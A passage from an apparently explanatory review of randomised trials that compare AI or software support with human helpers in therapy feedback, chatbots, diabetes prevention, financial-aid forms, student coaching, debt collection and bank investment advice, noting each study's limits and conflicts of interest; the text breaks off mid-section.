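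Hlynsson and colleagues also calculated that, given their data, there was a 79% probability that the true difference lies inside the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that AI is worse by more than that, and a 4% probability that it is better by more than that. Their best estimate of 0.10 standard deviations in favour of therapists is almost the same as the 0.11 from the earlier 31 trials. It is a reasonable guess that people write slightly more helpful feedback than software does. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,600 people in each group, all of whom answered the final questionnaire.

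The team registered the plan in April 2026, about seven months after recruitment began, so readers cannot confirm from the registry that the team chose the margin before any results came in. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, has received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the AI feedback.

A psychologist approved all the AI feedback before it went out. The psychologist changed nothing, which could mean that the drafts were good enough to send unchecked or that the psychologist let weak drafts through. There is no way to tell which, because no group received unchecked messages. The trial tested AI with human review, and Carlbring presents it that way, suggesting that the same psychologist may be able to help more patients if AI writes the first draft.

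The time saved could be large. At 20 minutes per client per week, a psychologist with 20 hours for online clients can support 60 people. If reading and approving a draft took 5 minutes (an assumption, since this depends on how closely the psychologist reads), they could support 240 in the same hours. But a service that believes the result for the unguided group could save more time by offering the programme without weekly feedback and having the psychologist focus on people who are not improving.

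### What people believed about the writer

Before treatment, 349 people rated how credible they found it with feedback from a therapist and with feedback from an AI. Of these, 74% found the therapist version more credible, 14% found the AI version more credible and 12% rated the two equally. But this had no visible effect on results. At the end of treatment, people who had been told that an AI was writing their feedback scored 0.7 points better than people who had been told it was a therapist, a difference well within chance.

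However, the deception only partly worked. After treatment, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those told it was a human averaged 46.5, and those told it was an AI averaged 26.5. Even people who had a therapist and had been told the truth averaged only 58. Participants had good reason to be suspicious, because the consent form had warned of possible deception and the adverts had mentioned AI. The researchers were therefore comparing two levels of doubt about whether a human was writing. A client who feels sure that a therapist is reading their homework might respond differently.

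The adverts may also have affected who took part. People who dislike the idea of AI feedback had less reason to sign up. About half of the participants said they would have preferred a human, and most of the rest had no preference. A clinic that switched all its clients to AI would also treat people who would never have joined such a trial. Labels can change how people rate a single reply, but those ratings are a different outcome from a reduction in anxiety over nine weeks of treatment.

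### Chatbots that deliver the whole treatment

In Stockholm, the AI only commented on exercises from a programme that psychologists had written. A therapy chatbot does much more, because it chooses the exercises, teaches them and talks about whatever the user brings up. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reports the largest recent trial, the Israeli one with 995 students. Its chatbot, Kai, runs inside ordinary messaging apps. It checks in with users every morning and evening, remembers earlier conversations and offers exercises from CBT and related therapies. After 12 weeks, Kai's users were about 2 points ahead of the students in group therapy on anxiety, but the group therapy had worked no better than waiting.

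The scores themselves show what happened. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, published them for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial:

| Group | Anxiety, before and after (0 to 21) | Depression, before and after (0 to 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 to 6.3 | 7.6 to 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 to 8.7 | 8.2 to 7.9 |
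| Waitlist | 7.5 to 8.7 | 7.9 to 8.9 |

Anxiety rose in both comparison groups during what the university called a period of prolonged security tensions in Israel. This rise accounts for more than half of Kai's advantage, since Kai's users improved by only 0.9 points. Preventing a rise in anxiety is worthwhile, but it is different from curing it. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was not clear whether students would actually feel less anxious or depressed.

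The recovery rates look more impressive. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of Kai's users dropped below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4% after group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist, according to ConsultantLive. But a student whose score falls from 10 to 9 counts as recovered, so a modest drop in the average score can move many students below the threshold.

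The students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 group therapy sessions, so poor attendance does not explain the result, but the format might. Each group had about 20 students sharing one psychologist for 90 minutes a week, while Kai's users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week in conversations entirely about them. Group therapy did help with depression, which ended 1.25 points lower than on the waitlist after adjustment, and the difference between Kai and group therapy on depression was too small to be reliable. A fairer test of whether software can replace a therapist would compare it with regular individual sessions. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes a planned second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling at the university.

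About 35% of the students in each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The similar rates are reassuring, though different kinds of people may have left each group. Among those who remained, Kai's users were still less anxious than the others. Of the students with access to Kai, 61% were still using it in week 12.

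Kai also had a human support team on call around the clock, according to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*. Software flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them and could contact the student directly. Every student in the Kai group had this safeguard. The trial excluded people who were suicidal or psychotic, which must have reduced how often clinicians needed to step in. Without the clinicians, Kai might do just as well on average anxiety scores, because most students never trigger an alert, but be much more dangerous for a few.

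The team had a stake in the result. Dolan (2026) notes in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. As precautions, an assistant with no connection to the company ran the random assignment, and the analysts did not know which group was which. But the students knew what they were getting and rated their own symptoms. The researchers registered the trial in May 2025, about a month after data collection began. They listed substance use among the six main outcomes, but the published abstract leaves it out of the main outcomes.

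Dartmouth has made a more ambitious claim for Therabot, the chatbot in the first clinical trial of generative AI for therapy. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, said the results were comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. People used Therabot for an average of about six hours, which he equated to eight therapy sessions. Symptoms fell by 51% in people with depression, 31% in people with generalised anxiety and 19% in people with eating disorders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. But the trial compared Therabot only with a waitlist, so the comparison with therapists rests on other studies with other patients. Clinicians also monitored what Therabot wrote, so this trial too tested supervised software.

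A fall in users' symptoms doesn't by itself show that the software helped, because people who volunteer for a trial when they feel bad often improve anyway. In the Stockholm group's earlier trial of 102 adults, *Anna vs. Judith*, participants either waited or had daily sessions for four weeks with one of two AI therapists. One offered CBT and the other psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the roots of problems in feelings and relationships. Social anxiety fell by 0.72 standard deviations with the CBT version, 0.79 with the psychodynamic version and 0.54 on the waitlist. Neither version was significantly better than waiting at the end of treatment, and only the psychodynamic version was a month later.

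The results were weaker again in a regular health service. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa, a chatbot, among people in London waiting for therapy on the National Health Service. Of the 625 people invited, 99 agreed to take part and 76 entered the trial, but 30 of those later dropped out. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, though the trial was much too small to rule out a useful benefit. Participants said that the chatbot's limitations put them off using it. Most of the people invited did not take part, whereas students who volunteer for a study of an AI companion may be unusually willing to talk to one.

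### What it means to have an alliance with software

In all of these trials except Wysa's, the researchers reported that users formed a therapeutic alliance with the software. A therapeutic alliance is the bond between a client and a helper, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. If Nadia had a careers counsellor, the bond would include her feeling that the counsellor respects her. Agreement on goals would mean they both want her to reach a decision by spring. Agreement on tasks would mean she sees why the budget exercise is worth doing.

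Therapists care about the alliance because it predicts who gets better. In face-to-face therapy, when a client's rating of the alliance rises, symptoms tend to be lower by the next session, according to research that Hlynsson and colleagues review. This holds even after accounting for people's tendency to think better of their therapist when they feel better. Software might help in the same way if people can form an alliance with it.

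Researchers usually measure the alliance by asking the client. A high rating shows that the client feels understood and agrees with the plan, which is possible whether the supporter is a person or a program. Nadia could agree with the goals and tasks in a workbook. The bond is more puzzling, since a chatbot may have no regard for her at all. Weizenbaum thought in 1966 that people typing to ELIZA supplied the sense of being understood themselves, and an alliance score cannot show whether a client is actually understood or only feels that way. Hlynsson and colleagues treat the question as open, citing a review titled *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* For treatment, though, it may not matter whether the regard is real, if feeling it helps people do difficult exercises.

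The Stockholm trial has the best evidence on this, because the clients in its four feedback groups rated the alliance every week. Ratings rose over the course of treatment and did not differ measurably by who wrote the feedback or by what the researchers had told clients about it. According to Stockholm University, some clients who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that the therapist had chosen the right profession. These clients felt a bond with a therapist who did not exist, so their ratings show how good the replies were, but not how people would feel about a helper they knew to be software. The clients who knew they had an AI are better evidence for that, though there were only 44 of them at the start.

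Hlynsson and colleagues also tested whether the alliance or the improvement came first. Among 86 people with complete data, a higher alliance rating in one phase of treatment predicted lower social anxiety in the next, but lower anxiety did not predict a higher rating later. This fits the idea that the alliance helps people improve, but the effect was tiny: one extra point on the alliance scale went with 0.11 points less social anxiety, out of 68. The researchers acknowledge that the finding would disappear if they corrected for the number of tests they ran. The people who worked alone did not rate any alliance, and they improved just as much.

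The Kai result looks stronger but is harder to interpret. Students rated the chatbot about as warm and competent as the human group therapists, and those who rated it higher improved more. But the registered plan was to collect these ratings only once, at the end of the 12 weeks, when students who felt better may have rated the chatbot higher for that reason. The questionnaire was also adapted from one about how people perceive counsellors, and ratings of warmth and competence don't cover agreement on goals and tasks.

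An alliance is not enough for a treatment to work, either. In *Anna vs. Judith*, users of each AI therapist formed an early alliance with it that stayed stable, but neither group was significantly better off than the waitlist group after four weeks.

Feeling understood by software may matter most to people who have few others to talk to. Very lonely students wrote Kai about 2,490 words a week, twice as many as the least lonely students. Kai's estimated effect on anxiety was 2.9 points for the very lonely students and 1.1 points for the least lonely. Group therapy also helped lonely students more with anxiety, so this pattern is not unique to software. An exploratory analysis suggested that lonely students gained more because they used Kai more, but students who were already improving may also have kept writing for longer.

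Dolan reports that Kai's users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. The researchers had predicted this in their registration, expecting that students would feel better and see less need for therapy. A student who has recovered saves time and money by not going. But about four in ten of the Kai users who began with clinical levels of anxiety still had them after 12 weeks, and some of those students may need a therapist but now be less inclined to look for one.

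## When do people need someone to help them act on a decision?

Many people who look for support already know what they want to do, such as lose weight, apply to college or pay off a loan, but they never start, or they start and then stop. Software has worked well when the obstacle is a timetable or a waiting list. Help from another person has made more difference when people have to fill in a confusing form, keep up months of unwelcome effort or keep an awkward promise, although they may no longer need a person's help with the form.

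Suppose Nadia decides to leave the insurance company in the spring. She still has to ring the pension provider, which she keeps putting off, and then fill in the transfer forms. She has to keep to her budget for four months, even after a weekend when she overspends. She has also told her careers counsellor that she will hand in her notice by the first of March, and if she breaks that promise she loses only a little pride. Help with these steps doesn't change her decision, but without it she may not carry the decision out.

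### A diabetes programme with and without coaches

In medicine, the right decision is often clear but hard to carry out. The Diabetes Prevention Program is a year-long course on diet and exercise for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. In its original trial, the program cut the risk of developing diabetes by 58%, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). Yet only about 35% of people whose doctors refer them to such a course take part, according to *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024).

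Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to one of two versions of the programme. In the first version, trained coaches led groups by video call, following a curriculum approved by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They held at least 16 sessions in the first six months and at least six more in the next six.

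The second version was a phone app called Sweetch and a digital scale that sent it the user's weight. The app also tracked movement, location, calendar entries and meals. If someone's calendar was full, for example, the software classed the problem as a lack of opportunity and chose a message to match. It then checked whether the person acted on the message and adjusted the content and timing of later ones. This method, trial and error guided by a reward, is called reinforcement learning. Mathioudakis (2026) notes in *AI for Diabetes Prevention* that the app did not use generative AI. The app also did not converse with users.

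The automated version had no coaches, but according to Abusamaan and colleagues' plan for the trial, the company's staff could contact each person up to five times to get them registered, and could help if the app or the scale failed. The coach-led programmes could also make up to five attempts to enrol someone.

Success meant keeping HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, below the diabetes threshold of 6.5% all year, and also doing at least one of these things by the end:

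- losing at least 5% of body weight
- losing at least 4% and averaging at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- lowering HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

Someone who weighed 90 kilos could succeed by losing 4.5 kilos, by losing 3.6 kilos and doing the exercise, or by meeting the blood sugar target alone. The CDC uses these targets to judge whether a programme is good enough. An outcome that people can reach in several ways, like this one, is called a composite. The results for its parts come from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review of the field by Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026).

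| Result | App (183 people) | Coaches (185 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Finished it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the composite outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and did the exercise | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (130 people in each group who began in the prediabetes range) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

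The trial tested whether the app was non-inferior to a coach, with a margin of 15 percentage points. That margin is wide when only 32% of people succeed with a coach, because an app with a true success rate of 17% would still fall within it. But the app group did only 0.2 points worse, and the confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points. So up to about a quarter fewer people could succeed with the app than with a coach, but probably not more.

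The blood sugar target may have made the two groups look more alike than they were. A change of 0.2 points can come from ordinary variation between tests, and people who reach the target by luck will do so equally often in both groups. Weight loss is harder to achieve by accident, and the share of people who achieved it was 3.1 percentage points higher with coaches, a difference of six people. That difference could easily be chance, but a real advantage for coaches would be most likely to appear in weight loss.

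The trial also had no untreated group, so nobody knows how many people would have succeeded without either programme. But the coaches seem to have got normal results. According to Patient Care Online's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial*, 13.5% to 35.5% of people in community programmes typically lose 5% of their weight, and the coached group's 20% is within that range.

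### Why more people started and finished with the app

People in the app group typically started after 11 days, compared with 26 days in the coached group, according to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*. A class can't start until enough people have enrolled, and each person has to be free when it meets. In Consultant360's interview *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention*, Mathioudakis said that many patients struggled to fit a class into their schedules and waited several weeks to begin.

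The gap might be wider in ordinary care. The researchers held back the app and scale for more than a week to measure how active people already were, and without that delay people could have started almost at once. They also made the classes easier to join than usual by paying the fees and by pausing group assignment whenever no class was due to begin within 30 days. The participants had also volunteered for a year-long study, which helps explain why 83% of the coached group started, compared with about 35% of people normally.

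The difference in finishing is harder to interpret because the two groups had to meet different criteria, and opening an app takes much less effort than attending a class. People in the coached group had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months and still be attending at least nine months after they began. People with the app had to use it in at least eight separate weeks over the same six months and still be using it nine months after installing it.

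About half of the gap in finishing comes from the gap in starting. Among people who started, 68% finished with the app and 61% with coaches. If the coached group had started at the same rate as the app group, and 61% of those who started had still finished, 57% of the whole group would have finished instead of 50%. The remaining seven points could come from the app's flexibility or from the easier definition.

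These results differ from those of the trials of self-help programmes, in which human guidance raised the share of people who finished by about 12 points. In those trials, the supporter was added to a programme that people could already use whenever they liked. Here the coach ran the programme, so people could use it only when the coach and the rest of the class were available. A weekly message from a person can keep someone going without giving them another appointment to arrange.

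The app's higher completion rate did not lead to more successes. Patient Care Online reports that 74% of people who succeeded with the app had finished the programme, compared with 56% of those who succeeded with a coach. This means about 37% of people who finished the app programme succeeded, against 23% of those who did not. In the coached group, the figures were about 35% and 28%. Mathioudakis and colleagues suggest that a few sessions with a coach may help people even if they leave early, while an app helps only those who keep using it.

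That is plausible, though people who finish are probably more determined to begin with. The extra finishers made little difference, which is to be expected even if finishing the app programme raises a person's chance of success by 14 points. With 14 more finishers in every 100 people, there would be about two more successes, far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

### What people used and what they preferred

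Usage and survey data suggest that the app's AI may not have been its most useful part. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed 151 people from the app group. Half of them opened the app on 98 days or fewer out of about 330, and use declined over the year. At the end, 50% of survey respondents agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and 47% agreed about weight tracking. Only 29% agreed about the notifications, which were the part the AI personalised and the closest thing the app had to a coach.

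People may not notice what influences them, so these ratings are weak evidence about what worked. Ekwunife and colleagues describe a better comparison, in which about 1,000 adults in rural India received either AI-personalised or standard health messages on WhatsApp. Personalising the messages made no difference to weight or exercise. The researchers did not assign people at random, but the result also suggests that seeing one's own weight each morning may help more than a well-chosen message.

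The third of people who used the app most had 2.6 times the odds of success of the third who used it least. For example, if 20% of the low-use group succeeded, about 39% of the high-use group would. Lalani and colleagues point out that people may have used the app more partly because they were succeeding. The high-use group was also older, with a median age of 65 versus 52. The researchers had expected younger people to do better with the app and older people with a coach. People who weighed more used the app less, so a service that replaced its coaches with an app could lose some of the people at greatest risk.

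Ease of use got more people through the app programme, but they did not like it more. EMJ reports that the coached programme scored higher on every part of a 30-question acceptability scale, with the largest gap in satisfaction. In the app group, 46.5% would have preferred a coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app. People in the coached group also had classmates, so its higher ratings may reflect their company as much as the coach.

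This is still one trial of one app. It was the only randomised trial among the 11 studies of AI programmes for preventing diabetes that Ekwunife and colleagues found.

### Filling in the form

Paperwork can stop people from acting on a decision they have already made. American students who want government help with college costs must complete a long form, the FAFSA, with details of their family's finances. J-PAL's *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* summarises a 2012 study in which Bettinger, Long and colleagues tested two ways of helping. They worked with H&R Block, a tax-preparation company whose offices already had much of the information the form requires.

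The researchers assigned low- and middle-income families who came in to have their taxes done to one of three groups. In the first group, the tax preparer offered to complete the aid form on the spot. Software copied answers from the tax return, and the preparer asked the family for the rest, which took about ten minutes. These families also received an estimate of the aid they could get. The second group received the estimate and encouragement to apply, but no help with the form. The third received none of these.

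In an experiment on college financial aid, help with the application form greatly increased applications, but information alone had no significant effect. Among students who still depended on their parents, help raised the share who applied from about 40% to 56%. In the three years after the experiment, 36% of high school seniors whose families had help completed two years of college, compared with 28% of those whose families did not.

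The service cost about $88 per participant. J-PAL puts the cost at $1,100 for each dependent student who enrolled because of it, which means about 8 in every 100 did so. For adults who supported themselves, the cost was $5,833 per additional enrolment, or about 1.5 in every 100. The form was a similar obstacle for both groups, but help with it leads people to enrol only if nothing else is stopping them, and an adult with a job and rent to pay may have several other reasons not to enrol.

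The experiment doesn't show whether people need a person to help them with paperwork, because no group had software fill in the form without a preparer. The benefit could have come from the software, from the preparer or from getting the task done before the family left the office. Ten minutes is too short to build much of a relationship, and the researchers suggested that a more automated service would cost less. The preparer may have mattered mainly because, in 2008, someone had to ask the remaining questions.

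### Studying as much as planned

Filling in a form takes one sitting, but some plans need effort every week. The economists Oreopoulos and Petronijevic studied this in *Student Coaching* (2018) with more than 4,000 undergraduates at a large Canadian university. Some students did a one-time online exercise about their goals. Others could also receive text messages with study advice, information and encouragement. A small group had a personal coach, an older student who met them regularly and contacted them without waiting to be asked.

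Students with a coach earned average grades about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students without one. If grades follow a bell curve, this would move an average student ahead of about 62% of the uncoached group. Neither the online exercise nor the texts had any effect on grades. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic thought the coaches succeeded because they started conversations regularly and worked to earn students' trust.

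The coached group was much smaller than the others, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The evidence that texts had no effect is stronger. A later paper by Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging* (2019), covers five years of online and text-message programmes with nearly 25,000 students. Some of the programmes included coaching by text, but none significantly improved grades. Students studied five to eight hours a week less than they planned to, and the programmes did not close that gap. The coaching made some students realise that good grades would take more work, but they lowered their expectations instead of working harder.

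This seems at odds with the German health app, where an automated text did as well as a phone call at bringing men back after a lapse. But returning to an app once takes a minute, and a reminder is enough for someone who has forgotten. A student avoiding a statistics course has not forgotten it, so a reminder doesn't address the problem. A coach can sit down with the student, find out what is going wrong and start the work with them, which a text cannot do.

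### Promises to a machine

Someone who is reluctant to act may still do so after promising to. Debt collection provides evidence on whether it matters who receives the promise. Debt collectors work for the lender, so they are not supporting the borrower, and paying promptly is not always best for the borrower. But repayment is easy to measure, and a borrower who promises to pay faces the same choice as Nadia will on the first of March.

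*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an online lender in China whose human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. The AI's voice was easy to recognise as synthetic. The AI told borrowers what they owed, sorted each reply into one of seven categories (such as agreeing to pay or asking for more time) and answered from a script.

The lender's own rules created two experiments:

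- Borrowers with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay normally heard only from the AI, while those who owed more heard from people by the sixth day at the latest. Borrowers just above and just below that line should be much alike, so a sudden difference in repayment at the line is probably due to the callers.
- Among some borrowers with larger debts, the lender chose at random who would hear from people throughout and who would hear from the AI on days 2 to 5 and from people after that.

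In the comparison at the 300-yuan line, borrowers who heard only from the AI had repaid less after a month, by 9% of the overdue amount, and the gap was still about 5% after a year. In the randomized experiment, the AI was 12 points behind by day 5. After people took over the calls, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 but was still 0.8 points at day 30. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

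Promises explain some of this. On the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay. They were also less likely to keep their promises. Borrowers who had promised the AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who had promised a person, even though those who had promised a person had until the end of the next day.

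Some of the promises counted as broken after AI calls were never made. A research assistant read 100 calls that the software had counted as promises and found a promise in only 84. Human callers had reason to report promises accurately, since the lender fined them 300 yuan for each false report and their typical monthly salary was about 5,000 yuan. But this mislabelling can explain only a few points of the 20-point gap.

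Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine and less ashamed to let one down, which fits the theory of supportive accountability. But the AI was also a worse caller. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for human callers, and it could do little for a borrower with a complicated problem. The human callers also called more often, though the shorter gaps between their calls explained less than 2 points of their 8.8-point lead on the first day.

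The human callers in the debt experiments were also more skilled than the AI, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from skill. The Stockholm trial of written feedback separated the effect of skill from the effect of being human, but nobody did this with the debt calls. The lasting damage from the AI's calls is a reason to think that skill was not the only cause, because borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person also paid less at first but caught up within days. However, those callers were still much better than the AI, so a person as bad as the AI might have done the same damage.

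The AI's long-run shortfall at the 300-yuan line was only about 2 points among borrowers with the best credit scores. Many of them had probably just forgotten to pay, so a reminder from any source would be enough. The shortfall was largest among borrowers with the worst scores, for whom paying meant giving something else up.

### What newer software could change

All of these experiments tested software that is now old. The tax software dates from 2008, the student messages from the following decade and the debt caller mostly from 2021 and 2022. The diabetes trial ended in December 2024, but its app could not hold a conversation. How much a newer system would change the results depends on why the older one succeeded or failed.

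Mathioudakis's slides list a version of Sweetch with a language model among the next steps. The app's advantage in getting people started should carry over to that version, since it came from being available at any hour. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026) reports the hope that such models could supply the trust and human connection that automated programmes lack. That might improve people's opinion of the app, but it would not necessarily help them lose more weight, because the coached group was far more satisfied with its programme and did only about as well as the app group.

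Newer software is most likely to replace a human helper when the task is paperwork. A language model can collect missing answers from a family, explain what a question means and complete the form in one sitting, and the tax preparers did little more than this. A convincing test would compare families who use such software, families who use a preparer and families who have neither.

The student results are less encouraging for software. Unlike the early texts, a language model can start a conversation and respond sensibly to the answer. But coaching by text did not raise grades in the later experiments, so better texts may not be enough. The successful coaches met regularly with students who knew they were expected to attend.

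The lender's upgrades to its AI give some evidence about promises. The AI improved most between August and October 2021, mainly in understanding speech, and the newer version collected 3 points more in the first five days. But the people who took over on day 6 collected about 3 points less, so the total hardly changed. The better AI seems to have collected from borrowers who would have paid a person a few days later anyway.

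A current voice model could talk for longer, deal with a borrower's problem and sound human, so the gap in skill has probably narrowed a lot. It is less clear whether borrowers would feel bound by a promise to something they knew was software. Until someone tests that, a service can divide the work between software and people. In Nadia's case, the software could send the reminders and fill in the pension forms, and her counsellor could ring on the first of March to ask whether she had handed in her notice.

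## Do people follow advice more readily when a human stands behind it?

People follow financial advice more readily when they know a person was involved in it, at least when the decision is risky. In an experiment at a German bank, customers' decisions matched the advice about 15 percentage points more often when a banker was involved, although the advice was no more accurate. Human advisers also affect whether clients stay with an automated investment service when markets fall. In both cases the person seems to help mainly by reassuring people, which could also make them follow bad advice.

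Before the counsellor rings Nadia on the first of March to help her carry out her decision, her union's programme may have advised her to stay until spring or to move her pension. Researchers have long disagreed about whether people accept advice like this from software. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported experiments in which people preferred a worse human forecaster to a better algorithm, even after seeing how both performed. People also tend to punish an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's, a pattern known with this preference as algorithm aversion. Other experiments, including those of Logg and colleagues in 2019, found the opposite, called algorithm appreciation. Jonaityte (2026) notes that people prefer algorithms in some settings because they expect them to be more accurate or less biased.

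### How the bank produced its advice

Most of these experiments compare a person with a machine. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied the arrangement banks are more likely to adopt, in which software drafts the advice and a banker has the final say. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Such loans can pay more than other fixed-income investments, but some borrowers default.

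The researchers trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. It was right about 73% of the loans they had held back for testing. For each loan, the software rated the risk on a seven-step scale and recommended investing or not investing.

In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. They gave a risk rating and a recommendation, saw the software's risk rating, and then gave their final answers. The researchers paid them for accuracy. The bankers moved towards the software but kept some of their own views, and their final recommendations agreed with the software's 70% of the time.

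The bankers changed the software's advice, and their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the original. The difference could be due to chance, since with only 27 bankers the result is compatible with anything from about 8 points worse to 2 points better.

### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting two of the bank's branches. Each customer considered the same ten loans and had 100 euros to invest or keep for each one. They made all ten decisions on their own, received advice, and then decided again. At least one customer in ten would be paid the real outcome of one randomly chosen decision.

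The researchers excluded seven people who had given the same answer throughout. They had randomly assigned the other 130 to one of three groups:

| What customers heard | Where the advice came from | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI advised them | The software alone | 45 |
| A banker working with an AI advised them | The bankers, after seeing the software's rating | 42 |
| A banker advised them | The same as in the second group | 43 |

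For the second and third groups, the researchers used the bankers' most common answer for each loan, though customers thought the advice came from one banker. The software's advice and the bankers' advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. They disagreed on two loans, and each was right about one of them.

Yang and colleagues measured advice-taking by whether a customer's final decision matched the recommendation. On the four loans where the software and the bankers gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched when customers knew a banker was involved, compared with 68% when they heard only from an AI. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised the share of matching decisions by 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 25). This estimate adjusts for differences in the advice and for how often customers had already agreed with it.

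The effect was 21 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier than moderate and 9 points for the rest. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but each has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a banker may also influence decisions about safer loans.

Following the advice raised customers' payoffs. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker and an AI had payoffs 45% higher than customers with an AI alone, and the whole gain came from the riskier loans. The estimate uses logarithms, which give heavy losses a lot of weight, so these customers did not necessarily have 45% more euros on average. Suppose a customer keeps 100 euros on each of nine loans and loses everything on the tenth. Avoiding that loss would raise the average payoff from 90 to 100 euros, or 11%, but would raise the log-based figure by about 59%.

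### Why a banker made a difference

Knowing that an AI had helped did not make the banker more persuasive. Customers who heard only about a banker followed the same advice 5 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. If customers had expected a banker and an AI to catch each other's mistakes, they should have followed the pair more than a banker alone.

A weakness of this comparison is that the researchers told the first two groups how accurate the AI was, but told the third group that the banker had experience and a financial interest in giving good advice. They removed this difference in a 2024 online experiment in which 100 German speakers considered the same ten loans. Everyone received the same recommendations and heard that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The only difference was whether the adviser was described as an AI or as a banker working with one.

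After exclusions, 87 people remained. With the banker involved, the share of decisions that matched the advice rose by 7 points, less than half the effect in the bank. The online participants were younger, they never saw a branch or a research assistant, and both groups got identical advice. Any of these, or chance, could explain the smaller effect.

Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed how accurate each kind of adviser would be. Their guesses averaged close to 70% for the AI and significantly lower for a banker. Controlling for the accuracy they expected from the AI and from a banker working with an AI did not change the result. So people seem to have followed the banker for some reason other than expecting better advice.

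Yang and colleagues argue that the banker made the decision feel more comfortable. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which people may weigh the content of a message (the central route) or respond to cues such as who is speaking (the peripheral route). These cues should matter more when people are unsure. In the online experiment, a banker's involvement raised emotional trust (how secure and comfortable people felt relying on the adviser) mainly among people who had been unsure of their first decisions. People with more emotional trust followed the advice more.

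This explanation fits the larger effect for risky loans, but the evidence for it is limited. Taking emotional trust into account reduced the banker's average effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, so most of it remains unexplained. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, and people may report more trust in an adviser because they have just followed the advice. Answers to the questions about cognitive trust, meaning belief in the adviser's competence, were not very consistent with one another, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of cognitive trust.

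### The same reassurance can carry bad advice

Yang and colleagues warn that a banker could lead customers to rely too much on poor advice. For each loan, a customer either follows the recommendation or does the opposite. Suppose a banker's involvement leads customers to follow the advice in 15 more decisions out of every 100, whether or not it is right. If the advice is right 70% of the time, about 10 or 11 of those decisions change from wrong to right and 4 or 5 from right to wrong, a net gain of 6 correct decisions. If the advice is right half the time, there is no net gain. If it is right only 30% of the time, customers make 6 more mistakes per 100 decisions.

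In the experiment, customers with a banker gained because the advice was better than a coin toss, but the banker had not improved it. If Nadia's union put a pensions specialist's name on every plan, members would probably follow the plans more often even if the specialist barely read them. This would help members whose plans were sound and harm those whose plans had the wrong pension date. Whether reviewers catch such errors is a separate question.

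### Advisers who keep clients in an automated service

Following advice once is different from sticking with it for years. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied a large American service in which an algorithm chose and managed clients' investments. Human advisers explained the plan, kept in touch and helped with matters such as tax and debt. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identified the service as Vanguard's. Greig works at Vanguard, which has a stake in the result.

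Every client had access to human help, so the researchers could not compare clients with and without an adviser. Instead, they compared clients of different advisers, in three steps:

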